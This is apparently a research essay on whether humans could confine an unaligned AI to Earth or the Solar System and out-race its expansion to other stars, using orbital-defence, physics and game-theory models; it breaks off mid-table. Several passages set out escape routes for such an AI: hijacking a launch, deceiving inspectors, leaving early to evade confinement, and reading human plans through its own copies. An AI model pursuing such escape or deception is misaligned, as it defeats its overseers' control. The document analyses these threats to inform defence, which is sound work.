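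The comparison with Iran's threat to shipping is less helpful for stopping an AI. Iran only had to create a modest risk to frighten shipowners and their insurers. An AI launching probes has no crews to lose and could treat a 20% failure rate as a 25% increase in costs. To hold it back, humans would need to physically stop nearly everything it launched.

In an online discussion of the debris study, one reader suggested that weapons already in orbit, such as lasers and interceptors, would block departure better than debris. Gravity slows anything fired up at them and speeds up their own shots downward. A laser in orbit has more power available than one on the ground because sunlight is steadier and stronger above the atmosphere, and the air weakens a beam fired from below. A climbing rocket is also fragile, and armouring it means protecting the whole vehicle, which may be ten times the size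 of its payload.

The same reader noted as a counterpoint that the weapons have to be spread around the planet, while the other side can launch everything at once from one place. Research on missile defence suggests that this is a serious weakness. The physicist David Wright (2026) explains in *Space-based Missile Defense* that a satellite in low orbit soon drifts out of range of any particular launch site, so even a large constellation has only a few interceptors in position at any moment. An attacker can overwhelm those few with a salvo. It can also first shoot some of them down from the ground with cheap short-range missiles, then launch through the gap this leaves.

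Wright applies this to a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each, at a cost of $25 billion. He finds that such light satellites could not carry enough propellant to reach a missile in time. Modern solid-fuel missiles burn out in about three minutes, and designers could reduce this to less than one minute.

A rocket leaving Earth should be an easier target than a missile. It takes about eight minutes to cross low orbit, by the debris study's estimate, and the defender can keep shooting at the payload after the engines stop. But an AI could send decoys along with its probes, and missile defence has never solved the problem of decoys. Above the atmosphere, they follow the same path as a real warhead.

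A blockade must also meet a much higher standard than a missile defence, which may save most of a country's cities by stopping most of an attack. The blockade fails as soon as one probe that can build more probes gets away. If the defender stops each launch with 99% probability, independently of the others, there is an even chance that at least one has escaped after 69 launches. After 500, the chance that the blockade has held is below 1%.

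No system for blocking departure from Earth exists yet. Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence plan, could need thousands of orbital interceptors (Scoles 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*), and companies are only now competing to build them. Other countries are also working on weapons in space, and Novelly (2026) reported in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* that China tested a satellite-based weapon in December. States might stop one another from finishing a blockade. CSIS describes a scenario in which China or Russia bans armed satellites from passing over its territory and threatens to shoot down any that do.

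For now, the simplest way to stop an AI from leaving Earth is to deny it a rocket. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports a speech in which Stephen Winchell, the director of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, said that the United States launches roughly 90% of all mass sent into orbit. He expected that share to pass 99% for a limited time as new rockets enter service. An AI that wanted to leave during that period would have to hijack an American launch, deceive the people inspecting it, or build its own launch industry where others could see it. Forethought did not analyse attacks on launch sites or on rockets in flight, but thinks they could be far more effective than debris.

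### From Earth to the Sun

If an AI gets industry into space, humans could still try to confine it to the Solar System. Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages, for control of Earth, the Sun and the galaxy. If nobody takes control of Earth through advanced AI or self-replicating machines, the contest moves to the Sun's energy and then to other stars. Stone guesses that the outcome is about 70% settled at the Earth stage, 30% at the Sun stage, and almost not at all at the galaxy stage.

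The main gain from expanding around the Sun would be a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit. The collectors power the mining of asteroids or planets for material to build more collectors, so the swarm grows exponentially. Stone thinks a complete swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, though he calls this a subjective opinion. Most of the growth comes at the end. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 plan, which starts by dismantling Mercury, 99% of the material arrives in the last four of 31 years.

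A small head start can therefore become a large lead. In Stone's model, the first mover has about five times as much energy as its rival near the end of construction. He estimates that collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If one actor starts with $500 million and a rival notices four years later, the rival has to spend $40 billion to catch up. Stone gives only a 20% chance that anyone could disguise the project as ordinary asteroid mining, and doesn't expect the disguise to last long.

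Everything here depends on the doubling time, which is how long the industry takes to double in size. If two sides grow at the same rate, the one that starts earlier stays ahead by a factor of

2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of five years, a one-year head start gives a lead of 15%. If both sides then kept growing peacefully until they had used up the Sun's output, they would split it about 53 to 47. With a doubling time of one month, the same head start gives a lead of about 4,000 to one, and the second side gets practically nothing.

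Daniel Kokotajlo, who posts as kokotajlod, thinks Stone's construction times are too long. Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a million-tonne colony would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to reach that mass, which takes about 47 doublings. At one doubling a month, this would take about four years, if the builders can get rid of the heat.

Kokotajlo also thinks Stone is focusing on the wrong competition, because anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too, and all of them would be expanding as fast as they could. In Kokotajlo's view, a one-year gap would be decisive, but nobody would allow one to open, just as the United States would not choose to forgo economic growth for a century. Stone replied that a weaker power might stake everything on space while its rivals competed on Earth, and overtake them that way.

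Tom Davidson, who studies explosive economic growth, raised a related doubt. He suggested that industry on Earth may be able to grow by so many orders of magnitude that one actor would gain a decisive lead before leaving the planet. The contest for the Sun would then matter little, though Davidson isn't sure this is right. Stone thinks space may have its own dynamics, such as the chance to seize resources early and defend them, or to shut others out.

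Little work has gone into settling this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but very little about how long it would take AI to build particular technologies. It identifies only one public exception, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system built by robots, which could double in a matter of weeks. If industry in space could double as quickly, Kokotajlo's estimate of four years would be closer to correct than Stone's estimate of decades, and a lead of a few months might decide who controls the Sun.

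Stone points out that a latecomer can catch up by putting its collectors closer to the Sun, where they shade the first mover's. The first mover can respond by moving its own closer still, until the heat becomes unmanageable. A latecomer with better engineering could therefore win, unless the first mover used its early energy to stop it by force. Stone expects that the first mover could do this but says it is unclear exactly how.

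### What the Sun's owner could stop

Stone's argument that the Sun matters more than the stars also bears on whether one actor could stop another from reaching them. He imagines two actors with limited resources. The first heads straight for Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there, while the second starts by building one around the Sun. The first has no swarm to launch its craft. A conventional rocket could hardly make the trip in much less than 100 years, and a craft pushed by lasers depends on equipment in the Solar System that the second actor could interfere with. Meanwhile, the second is building the means to send much faster craft to thousands of stars.

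For an AI that wants the whole reachable universe, though, a slow escape may be nearly as good as a fast one. Suppose a probe takes 400 years to reach the nearest star, builds a swarm there, and uses it to launch fast probes. At Ord's figure of about three galaxies lost per year, the AI would lose about 1,200 galaxies during the trip, or six in every 100 million reachable galaxies. This holds only if nobody overtakes the probe or gets to the galaxies first.

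So the Sun's owner has to catch every probe, slow or fast, or start expanding too. If it expands, it also competes for the galaxies, and the blockade matters mainly for the head start it provides.

### Whether humans would be there at all

All this assumes that the aligned AIs have a presence in space, or at least permission to act there. Otto Barten doubts this assumption in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*. He worries that a hostile AI that escaped into space could use resources there to attack Earth with a weapon that no defender on the ground could withstand. He concludes that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could make from the rest.

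A commenter replied that large structures in space are fragile. A defensive AI on Earth might wreck a giant laser with a projectile far cheaper than the laser, so Earth could have the advantage until industry in space had grown much larger. Barten tended to agree, but he thought a hostile AI could go farther out and build up its strength there.

His rule is even harder to satisfy when the aim is to confine the AI. Defending Earth requires enough strength to survive an attack, but confining an AI also requires finding it anywhere in the Solar System before it sends anything to another star. The defenders would also need the authority to do this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to explore and use, and Stone notes that building a Dyson swarm is currently legal. Inspecting departing probes would require an agreement among states. A military AI told to protect one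 country's territory might watch a suspicious mining operation grow for years without instructions to interfere.

### The advantage of leaving first

Forethought considers an actor that sends out a self-sufficient craft, able to build industry and eventually do anything people on Earth could do. The actor then blocks anyone else from leaving, which keeps everything outside for itself. Forethought is discussing human actors, and it doubts the plan would work. Other states would resist, and they could delay the first craft with craft that were not self-sufficient. An actor strong enough to suppress all of these states could probably have taken over the Earth directly.

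An unaligned AI might find the plan more attractive than humans would. It doesn't need to take a population with it, keep anyone's satellites working or maintain relations with the people left behind. Humans who want to confine it have to guard every route out for as long as it exists, because it only needs to escape once. It can then try to block humans from leaving, from a position where it has continuous sunlight and can see rockets coming.

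The AI would still need time to build up its industry, and its first factories would be vulnerable. Humans who reacted within months could probably destroy them, or at least send something after them. But if the industry doubled every few weeks, humans might not have many months.

This creates a problem for humans who want to use denial as a threat. An AI that learns of their plan to confine it could leave early to escape the threat, and perhaps threaten them with confinement instead. A commenter on the debris study worried about a similar standoff between Earth and a future Moon colony, in which each could cut the other off but might be unable to retaliate afterwards, so each would have a reason to act first. Humans would be least likely to provoke an early departure if they made the threat while they still controlled the rockets, because once an AI has its own, the threat may only prompt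 it to leave sooner.

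## Physical and evolutionary models of a race to settle the stars

If a blockade fails, or humans never attempt one, they can still contest the AI's expansion by sending their own probes. Whether this would worry the AI depends on who would win the race and how much would be left afterward. Models of such a race make strong simplifying assumptions, and some were developed to explain why astronomers see no aliens, which is a different problem from deterring an AI.

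### A frontier that selects for speed

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tried to predict how settlers would behave without first guessing what they would want. Whatever goals the first settlers have, he argued, the fastest ones will eventually have the frontier to themselves. The argument needs several assumptions:

- Nothing travels faster than light.
- Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it. Nobody can enforce property rights there, least of all against probes moving at a large fraction of light speed.
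- Settlers have varied goals, act on them independently and pass them on to the colonies they found.
- All colonies have the same technology, and it has stopped improving.
- The process lasts for many generations, each of which settles some stars and then launches probes at others farther out.

Hanson also treats stars as identical and evenly spread. If a colony meets no competitors, the number of new colonies it can expect to found is

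G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources it has left at launch after building its launching equipment, C is the amount each probe uses, and A is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose one in 100 probes survives. A colony that waits until it can build 1,000 probes founds ten new colonies. A rival that launches as soon as it can build 100 founds only one, but does so earlier. After enough generations, the rival's descendants are far ahead of everyone else's and get first choice of the empty stars.

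This can happen whenever G is above 1, because some settlers can trade the surplus colonies for speed by leaving earlier, flying faster or flying farther. The frontier becomes stable only when G equals 1. On average, only one probe from each frontier colony then survives, however many it launches, and the settlers move outward at the highest average speed that keeps their numbers from shrinking.

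Such settlers would devote a great deal of their resources to making probes sturdier. If one plain probe in a trillion survives, halving the danger at every point along the way raises the odds to one in a million, so a colony should value a million of these sturdier probes as much as a trillion plain ones. Halving the danger again raises the odds to one in a thousand.

The colonists would also put off leaving until their colony's growth began to slow, at least if the danger per light year is constant. Hanson suggests that the same may hold for the first departure from the Solar System. If so, an AI whose industry around the Sun was still growing quickly would have a good reason to wait. Waiting would give humans longer to notice the AI, but would also let it launch more when it left.

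Settlers who fall behind keep racing, because lineages that give up easily leave few descendants near the front. They take whatever supports quick growth and ignore the rest. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A second, slower wave could then use the resources left behind. It would reach about half the first wave's volume if it moved at 79% of the first wave's speed.

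In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter for general readers, Hanson adds that no probe can reliably travel a million light years in one go, and that settled stars are so easy to defend that invading them isn't worthwhile. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will describe at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

The chapter also describes a less desolate ending. A colony could leave a few residents behind with almost no effect on its place in the race. Those residents could soon repopulate the burnt region, and later arrivals could not push them out because defence takes few resources. Whoever led the frontier would therefore also decide who owned the territory behind it.

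According to the chapter, while the home system is still growing and innovating, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules of the race. Once its growth slows, it can no longer influence settlers who are far enough away. Humans who wanted to hold an AI to an agreement about space would need arrangements in place before growth slows.

Two other works connect rivalry with aggressive expansion, but neither adds much support. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) describes a simulation of civilisations that range from mutually beneficial to parasitic. When the civilisations could settle other stars, even at speeds between a hundred-thousandth and a thousandth of the speed of light, parasitism became markedly more successful, and its peak numbers roughly doubled. But civilisations in the simulation travel faster the more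 parasitic they are, so much of this advantage is built into the model. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) predicts very aggressive expansion and resource use if one civilisation releases several kinds of probe with competing goals, but it does not derive this prediction from its model.

*Against the Empire* (2008) draws the opposite lesson, treating Hanson's scenario as almost a proof that expansionism is absurd. It argues that humans can avoid the danger because they can already see it, long before they could settle a single star. But settlers don't all have to agree, and an unaligned AI could foresee the waste just as clearly and still choose to race rather than lose.

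Hanson's model fits a race between humans and an AI poorly in that it relies on selection over many generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes fly straight from the Solar System to each galaxy, and their offspring fly straight to the stars inside it. Selection would have very little effect over two generations, so the result would depend mostly on the resources each side had at the start.

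### What resources can buy

Sandberg's *Space races* works out the cost of speed for a side with a stock of mass R. The side turns a fraction f of it into probes of mass m and converts the rest into launch energy, with perfect efficiency. It then has fR/m probes and (1 − f)Rc² of energy. Each probe needs (γ − 1)mc², where γ is the Lorentz factor, a number that starts at 1 for a probe at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives

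(γ − 1) × fRc² = (1 − f) × Rc²

which simplifies to γ = 1/f. The speed is c√(1 − f²).

| Share of resources made into probes | Lorentz factor | Share of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 44% |
| 50% | 2 | 87% |
| 20% | 5 | 98% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.995% |

A side soon has to give up many targets for a small gain in speed. If it cuts the share of its resources devoted to probes from half to a tenth, it can reach a fifth as many targets, and its probes arrive only 13% sooner.

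In a race, however, arriving slightly sooner is enough. Suppose two sides start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans. The side with more resources can send a probe of the same mass to every target the other side has chosen, and use the remaining resources to make its own probes faster.

If an unaligned AI has 1% of the resources and turns half of them into probes, the probes travel at 87% of light speed. An aligned AI with the other 99% can launch just as many at a Lorentz factor of 198, or about 99.999% of light speed, and reach every target first. A much smaller advantage would also be enough. With a split of 51 to 49, the probes from the side with more resources have a Lorentz factor of 2.08 instead of 2, and they reach a target a million light years away about 14,500 years before the other side's.

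Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a star from its first settler, because the settler could ruin the resources instead of surrendering them. The loser of the race therefore gets nothing.

Taylor's theorem guarantees a coalition with 99% of the resources at least 99% of the expected shares. In this race, a coalition with 99% of the resources, or even 51%, could take everything. A threat by humans with aligned AI to contest the race therefore has enormous force if they are ahead, but none if they are behind.

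The threat matters more when neither side knows who will be ahead at launch. If the AI thought humans had a 30% chance of being richer by then, it would expect to get 30% fewer galaxies with a race than without one. Neither side could be very sure of its lead when industry doubles every few weeks.

### How a poorer side could win something

Secrecy would make the race much less one-sided. A side with 1% of the resources could give up on most targets and concentrate everything on a few. If the richer side spread its resources evenly, the poorer side could outspend it at nearly one target in 99, and so win about 1% of them. In the same way, humans with 20% of the resources could win almost a quarter of the targets from an AI with 80%.

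This strategy fails if the AI discovers which targets the humans have chosen, because it can move enough resources there to win those too, though it might have to leave some other targets for later. Sandberg therefore expects hidden information and random choices of target to matter a great deal. An AI that could read human plans, or had copies of itself inside human institutions, would have a large advantage.

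A limit on speed would also help the poorer side, and such a limit could have several causes. One is that a probe that brakes with a rocket must carry fuel for braking, and launching that fuel takes energy too. Even with a perfect rocket that turns mass into light, the probe must weigh 3.7 times its payload at a Lorentz factor of 2 and 19.9 times at a factor of 10. Including the launch, the faster trip takes about 27 times as much energy. Longer journeys need less fuel for braking because the expansion of space also slows the probe.

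Dust is another problem, because hitting a 2.5-microgram grain at about 13% of light speed would release enough energy to break every chemical bond in a 30-gram probe. By this measure, a one-tonne probe could survive the same grain at a Lorentz factor of nearly 300, though a more realistic limit would be lower. Thin gas in space also heats a probe as it flies. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12, while a thin rod one metre long could go up to 96 before getting that hot.

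Once both sides reach the limit, more resources allow more attempts but no longer an earlier arrival. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets, since each might arrive a little early or survive where a rival's probe fails. Each side's share of the contested targets would then be closer to proportional to its resources, and humans with a fifth of the resources could expect to take roughly a fifth of the targets.

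The limit could differ between sides. A richer side might keep some of its advantage by building heavier probes, which withstand bigger grains. It could also take the safe targets and leave the poorer side only the risky ones.

### Overtaking and refuelling

A side that expects to lose an even race might try to leave early, before anyone notices. Over long distances, however, a head start is worth surprisingly little. If the leader travels at speed v₁ and a pursuer leaves d years later at speed v₂, the pursuer arrives first at any target farther away than the distance L at which the two sides of this condition are equal:

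L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Suppose that an AI launches a probe at 90% of the speed of light and humans launch one ten years later at 99%. The humans' probe takes about 0.101 fewer years to travel each light year, so it catches up about 99 light years out, 110 years after the AI's launch, and reaches any more distant star first. If both probes have mass m, the AI's needs kinetic energy of 1.3mc² and the humans' needs 6.1mc², nearly five times as much.

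| Leader's speed | Pursuer's speed | Leader's energy | Pursuer's energy | Ten-year lead is lost beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.3mc² | 6.1mc² | 99 light years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 6.1mc² | 21.4mc² | 1,100 light years |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 21.4mc² | 69.7mc² | 11,100 light years |

All of these distances are small compared with the 2.5 million light years to Andromeda. On that journey, a pursuer at almost the speed of light could leave 25,000 years after a probe travelling at 0.99 and still arrive first. Against a probe travelling at 0.9999 it could afford to wait only 250 years. An early start is therefore safe only if the probe is already travelling close to the limit. (The condition ignores the expansion of space, so it applies within the Milky Way and to its neighbours but not to the far edge of the reachable universe.)

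This weakens the case for a slow escape from the Solar System. A probe that takes 400 years to reach the nearest star would arrive after one that leaves 390 years later at half the speed of light. Humans would need to know where the AI's probe was heading and keep enough industry to launch a faster one, but they would have centuries to do it.

Sandberg points out that competing groups may all do best to wait until their technology stops improving, after which the richer group wins. The poorer group therefore has the most to gain from leaving secretly before then. A threat to confine an AI might similarly provoke it to leave early, though it would gain less by fleeing if humans could overtake it.

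A slower side can also arrive first by gathering resources on the way. In one example from *Space races*, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 0.55 of light speed, so a direct trip would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and pools their resources, it can reach the target in 214 years.

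The rival has to gather resources for at least seven years, by which time its share of nearby space holds about one solar system's worth. If it gathers for more than 40 years, it can't win even at the speed of light. The example also assumes that the rival can use each new star immediately. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that this would take about 40 years. That delay would cancel the whole gain over 200 light years but make almost no difference over two million.

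Sandberg calls the direct flight a major strategic mistake because the richer group could have claimed the same nearby stars first. A race for distant galaxies would probably begin as a race for the stars around the Sun. By contesting those stars, humans who are unsure what the AI wants would threaten both an impatient AI that cared about nothing farther away and a patient one that needed nearby stars to reach the rest.

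### How much a race would burn

Even the winner of a race to settle the stars might use up many of the resources it was competing for. An AI that wanted to use those resources would then have a reason to avoid the race, even if it expected to win.

Wei Dai's objection to the argument for a 99% share also rests on waste. Following Hanson, Dai expects a great deal of it. Dai argues that if a side can burn more resources to claim a larger share of the universe, the game is not constant-sum, even if everyone would in practice negotiate to avoid the worst outcome. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that burning more would help. As he understands it, a very small fraction of available resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so using more would gain little. Greenblatt said he had not looked into it seriously and might be totally wrong.

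Sandberg's figures support Greenblatt on speed. At a Lorentz factor of 3.7, or 96% of light speed, the mass-energy of one solar system could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10²² stars. (The published figure is a tenth of this, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Even at a Lorentz factor of 100 million, far beyond what known materials are likely to survive, settlers would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as they would at a factor of 2.

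Toby Ord used to think Hanson was probably right, but in a 2026 comment he put the chance that uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would squander most of its resources at something like 30%. He had noticed that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost. A race could use nearly all the starlight emitted while it lasted, and so look like Hanson's wildfire, yet consume less than a millionth of the galaxy's resources. During a 100,000-year race across the Milky Way, for example, the Sun would radiate only about one part in 150 million of its mass-energy.

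Ord doubts that settlers would burn much more than this to go faster. Each increase in speed saves less time than the last and requires better shielding, and it is hard to use up a star's long-term energy quickly. He also doubts that the race within a galaxy would last enough generations for selection to produce Hanson's settlers, since probes can probably reach every star in one or two hops. He is less confident about settlement between galaxies.

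Dai replies that rivals can send more ships, including warships and escorts, instead of faster ones. This avoids the main problem with spending on speed, which is that a ship can only go so fast. There is no obvious limit to how many ships a side might want. Sandberg allows for the same possibility when he says that lottery-ticket probes could in principle use any amount of resources.

The number of probes each side sends could matter even if the sides never fight. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a lone probe that landed at the centre of a similar galaxy would need at least 50,000 years to spread to the edge. If a rival arrived 10,000 years later with a probe for every star, the first side could have reached only about 4% of the galaxy's disc by then. A side that wanted the whole galaxy would have to send a swarm from the start, and its rival would have to respond with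 a larger one.

How much of a star's resources the race could use up depends on how quickly settlers can turn the star into ships. If they can use only its light, most of its energy will remain when the race ends. Dai suggests that they could instead feed matter to small black holes, which would convert it into radiation much faster. If probes can't fly directly across the universe, intermediate colonies would keep finding new targets worth using their resources to reach.

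Probes that collect fuel in flight might add to the waste. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* models probes that scoop up material between stars or galaxies. The probes would have to accelerate whatever they kept and expel the rest behind them so fast that later arrivals could hardly use it. It is doubtful that they would be faster than ordinary coasting probes.

Ord accepts that a contest to build the most ships might be extremely wasteful, but thinks nobody yet has a strong argument either way. That seems right, because although the physics makes it fairly unlikely that settlers would burn most of the universe to travel faster, we can infer little from it about how many ships two frightened rivals would build. Dai has also sketched a two-galaxy game in which both sides sacrifice much of what they own, though the result depends on how spending affects each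 side's share.

### Locust values

Some AIs might not mind waste, which this section has so far assumed every side would rather avoid. Locust values are goals that favour fast expansion and consumption over any other use of resources. An AI with these values would use up a galaxy's resources just to reach the next one sooner.

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked how much of an advantage this would be. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding at the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could focus entirely on expansion until they reached the most distant galaxies and create the happy lives afterwards.

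The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry the extra instructions, but these might add only a billionth to the data on board and slow each probe by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year, or less than four days, behind. In an endless universe even this handicap would eventually decide the race, but the reachable universe is too small for it to matter. Shulman also expected little drift in the Eudaimonians' goals, since computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

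Hanson largely agreed in a comment. He wrote that a side controlling much of the frontier at the start can control much of what remains unburned at the end if it first competes as aggressively as everyone else. That takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader pointed out that the Eudaimonians must also be able to defend what they have claimed, or they will have to spend everything on weapons and never start living happy lives.

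Shulman's argument works best if most of the universe survives the race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored the alternative in a 2025 talk. Suppose burning an entire galaxy gets a side's probes to the next one 1% faster. The Locusts will do it without hesitation. The Eudaimonians can copy them, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies they should, but doing so destroys the galaxies they are racing to settle.

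An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would face the same problem, since it also needs the galaxies intact. Carlsmith argues that it and the Eudaimonians could both gain by agreeing to race less wastefully. The Locusts would refuse because they like the burning. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require someone to stop agents like the Locusts from arising or becoming powerful, and he worries about how much control over everyone else that might take. Greenblatt considers strongly locust-like values fairly unlikely.

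If humans faced such an AI, threatening to make the race wasteful would be useless. They would have to threaten to reach the galaxies first or to confine the AI, since either would prevent it from expanding. The AI would have little interest in a treaty that slowed everyone down. Humans could offer it some territory of its own, but it would use that up quickly and have every reason to seek more.

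Humans would also need to be careful about what they launched. To contest an AI's expansion, they might have to send out huge numbers of self-copying probes quickly, with orders to expand now and do something worthwhile later. If the safeguards on a few probes failed and they lost the order to do something worthwhile, they would become locusts themselves and only expand, and nobody could call them back once they were far enough away.

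## Game models of contested expansion and who loses from waste

The resources a race to expand into space would consume depend partly on how many ships each side chooses to build. Game theory can predict that number, which physics alone cannot determine, given what each side wants and what its spending achieves. Most of the relevant models come from the economics of lobbying, lawsuits and war. They show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions would hold in space.

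### A race for a second galaxy

In Wei Dai's two-galaxy game, two sides each own half of one galaxy, and nobody yet owns a second. Each side can burn some of what it owns on settling the second galaxy, and it wins a share of that galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If side A spends a and side B spends b, measured in galaxies, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

Each extra unit of spending costs A one unit of the first galaxy and wins it b/(a + b)² units of the second. A should keep spending until the gain has fallen to the cost:

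b/(a + b)² = 1

B faces the same problem, so a = b and the condition becomes 1/(4a) = 1. Each side therefore spends 0.25. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own spending.

Each side has now burned half of what it owned and won half of the second galaxy, so it ends up with 0.75. If they had split the second galaxy peacefully, each would have had 1. The race leaves both with a quarter less and gives neither an advantage over the other.

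Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study competition for political favours. The waste arises because a side's share depends only on how its spending compares with its rival's. If both double their spending, their shares stay the same and both are poorer. The model also sets no limit on how much spending is useful. If spending more than 0.01 of a galaxy achieved nothing, perhaps because sending more probes to any star would no longer help, each side would spend 0.01 and end up with 0.99.

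Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that two sides in a Tullock contest can never both settle on spending nothing, because either could then take the whole prize with the smallest possible effort.

A more general version of the contest gives A a share of a^m/(a^m + b^m), where m measures how decisive spending is. Dai's game has m = 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that a lower m means that luck plays a larger part. By their formula, each side in the two-galaxy game spends m/4:

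| Decisiveness (m) | Each side spends | Each side ends up with | Share of both galaxies burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

m should be fairly low if dust destroys probes at random or if neither side knows the other's targets, but it is very high if a slightly faster probe always wins.

Adding rivals would increase the waste. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives a formula in which n equal rivals in a contest with m = 1 together burn (n − 1)/n of the prize's value. If ten sides each owned a tenth of the first galaxy, each would burn 90% of its holding and end up with 0.11 galaxies, compared with 0.2 under a peaceful split. A long series of contests could be wasteful too. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that two rivals always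 burn less than the full value of the prize, but the upper limit approaches the full value as the number of battles needed to win increases.

People playing Tullock contests for money behave roughly as the theory predicts, at least in the simple case. In a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt, players in a contest with m = 1 spent 56% of the prize on average, compared with the predicted 50%.

These results don't show how much a real race would waste. *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016) varies m and also lets one side's spending count for more than the other's. It proves that any two positive payoffs adding up to less than the prize can be equilibrium payoffs. Dai's game therefore shows that a race could be very wasteful, but different parameters could give a different amount of waste.

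### If humans care less about the prize

So far both sides have valued the second galaxy equally. Suppose that the AI still values it at 1 while humans value it at only 0.2, with both still counting what they spend at full value. If humans spend h and the AI spends s, they stop when

0.2s/(h + s)² = 1 and h/(h + s)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives s = 5h, so humans win a sixth of the second galaxy. Substituting back gives h ≈ 0.028 and s ≈ 0.139. The humans' sixth is worth 0.033 to them, so they gain about 0.006 after their spending. The AI gains about 0.69 after its own.

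The same calculation for other human valuations, with gains again counted after spending, gives:

| Humans' value for the second galaxy | Humans' share | Humans gain | AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 0.006 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.056 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If humans stayed out, the AI could take the whole second galaxy using almost no resources and gain 1. At a human valuation of 0.2, the race reduces the AI's payoff by 0.31 and raises the human payoff by 0.006, so the AI loses about 55 times as much as humans gain. Carrying out a threat to race could therefore do the AI a lot of damage, but the threat is barely credible. If racing also brought humans a further expected loss of more than 0.006, such as from a small risk of retaliation on Earth, they would do better to stay out, and the AI could work this out too.

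Humans might try to solve this by putting an aligned AI in charge of the race and instructing it to compete as though the second galaxy were worth 1. Both sides would then spend 0.25, and the unaligned AI would gain only 0.25. But if the race took place, humans would lose 0.15, because they would spend 0.25 to win half a galaxy, and that half is worth only 0.1 to them.

Humans could make a threat to race more believable, while giving up less, by setting aside resources for it that they had no better use for, such as stars nobody planned to live near. In the formula from Díaz-García and colleagues, a side's effort depends on how much it values the resources it spends relative to the prize. The humans in this example fight weakly because they would be spending resources they value fully on a prize they value at a fifth of full value. If they also valued those resources at a fifth, they would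 fight exactly as hard as the AI.

An AI that could do a great deal with each star would have the opposite problem. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two sides that split their resources between producing goods and arming, then fight over everything they produced. The more productive side arms less because it gives up more output for each weapon. At m = 1, a side four times as productive as its rival wins only a third of the total.

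Trade after the race would also strengthen the humans' position. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) shows that when a winner can resell the prize to a rival who values it more, both sides compete as if it were worth the resale price. Suppose the AI would buy the humans' share of the second galaxy at a price equivalent to 0.6 for the whole galaxy. Each side would spend 0.15 and win half, and the humans would sell their half for 0.3. They would gain 0.15, about 27 times as much as without trade, while the AI's gain would fall from 0.69 to 0.55. An AI that expected to trade with humans later would therefore have more reason to believe that they would race.

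The threat could also disappear. Hirshleifer compares the Tullock contest with one in which shares depend on the difference between the two sides' spending, so a side that spends nothing still gets a share. He thinks this fits conflicts with sanctuaries and imperfect information, where a tired or distracted victor leaves some of the spoils behind. In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and takes 93% of the prize, while the second spends nothing and keeps 7%. Humans in the second side's position would not race, and the AI would know that.

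I doubt that a side that sent no probes to a galaxy could end up with part of it, so the Tullock form seems closer to a race for empty stars. Hirshleifer's alternative may describe a conflict over territory that humans already occupy.

### When one side is richer

Dai's game gives both sides the same resources. Suppose instead that humans own a fraction r of the first galaxy, with r below a quarter, and that both sides again value the second galaxy at 1. Humans would like to spend 0.25 but cannot afford it, so they spend everything they have. The AI's best response is to spend √r − r, which leaves humans with a share of √r:

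| Humans own | Humans win | AI loses, compared with no race |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the first galaxy | 50% of the second | 0.75 |
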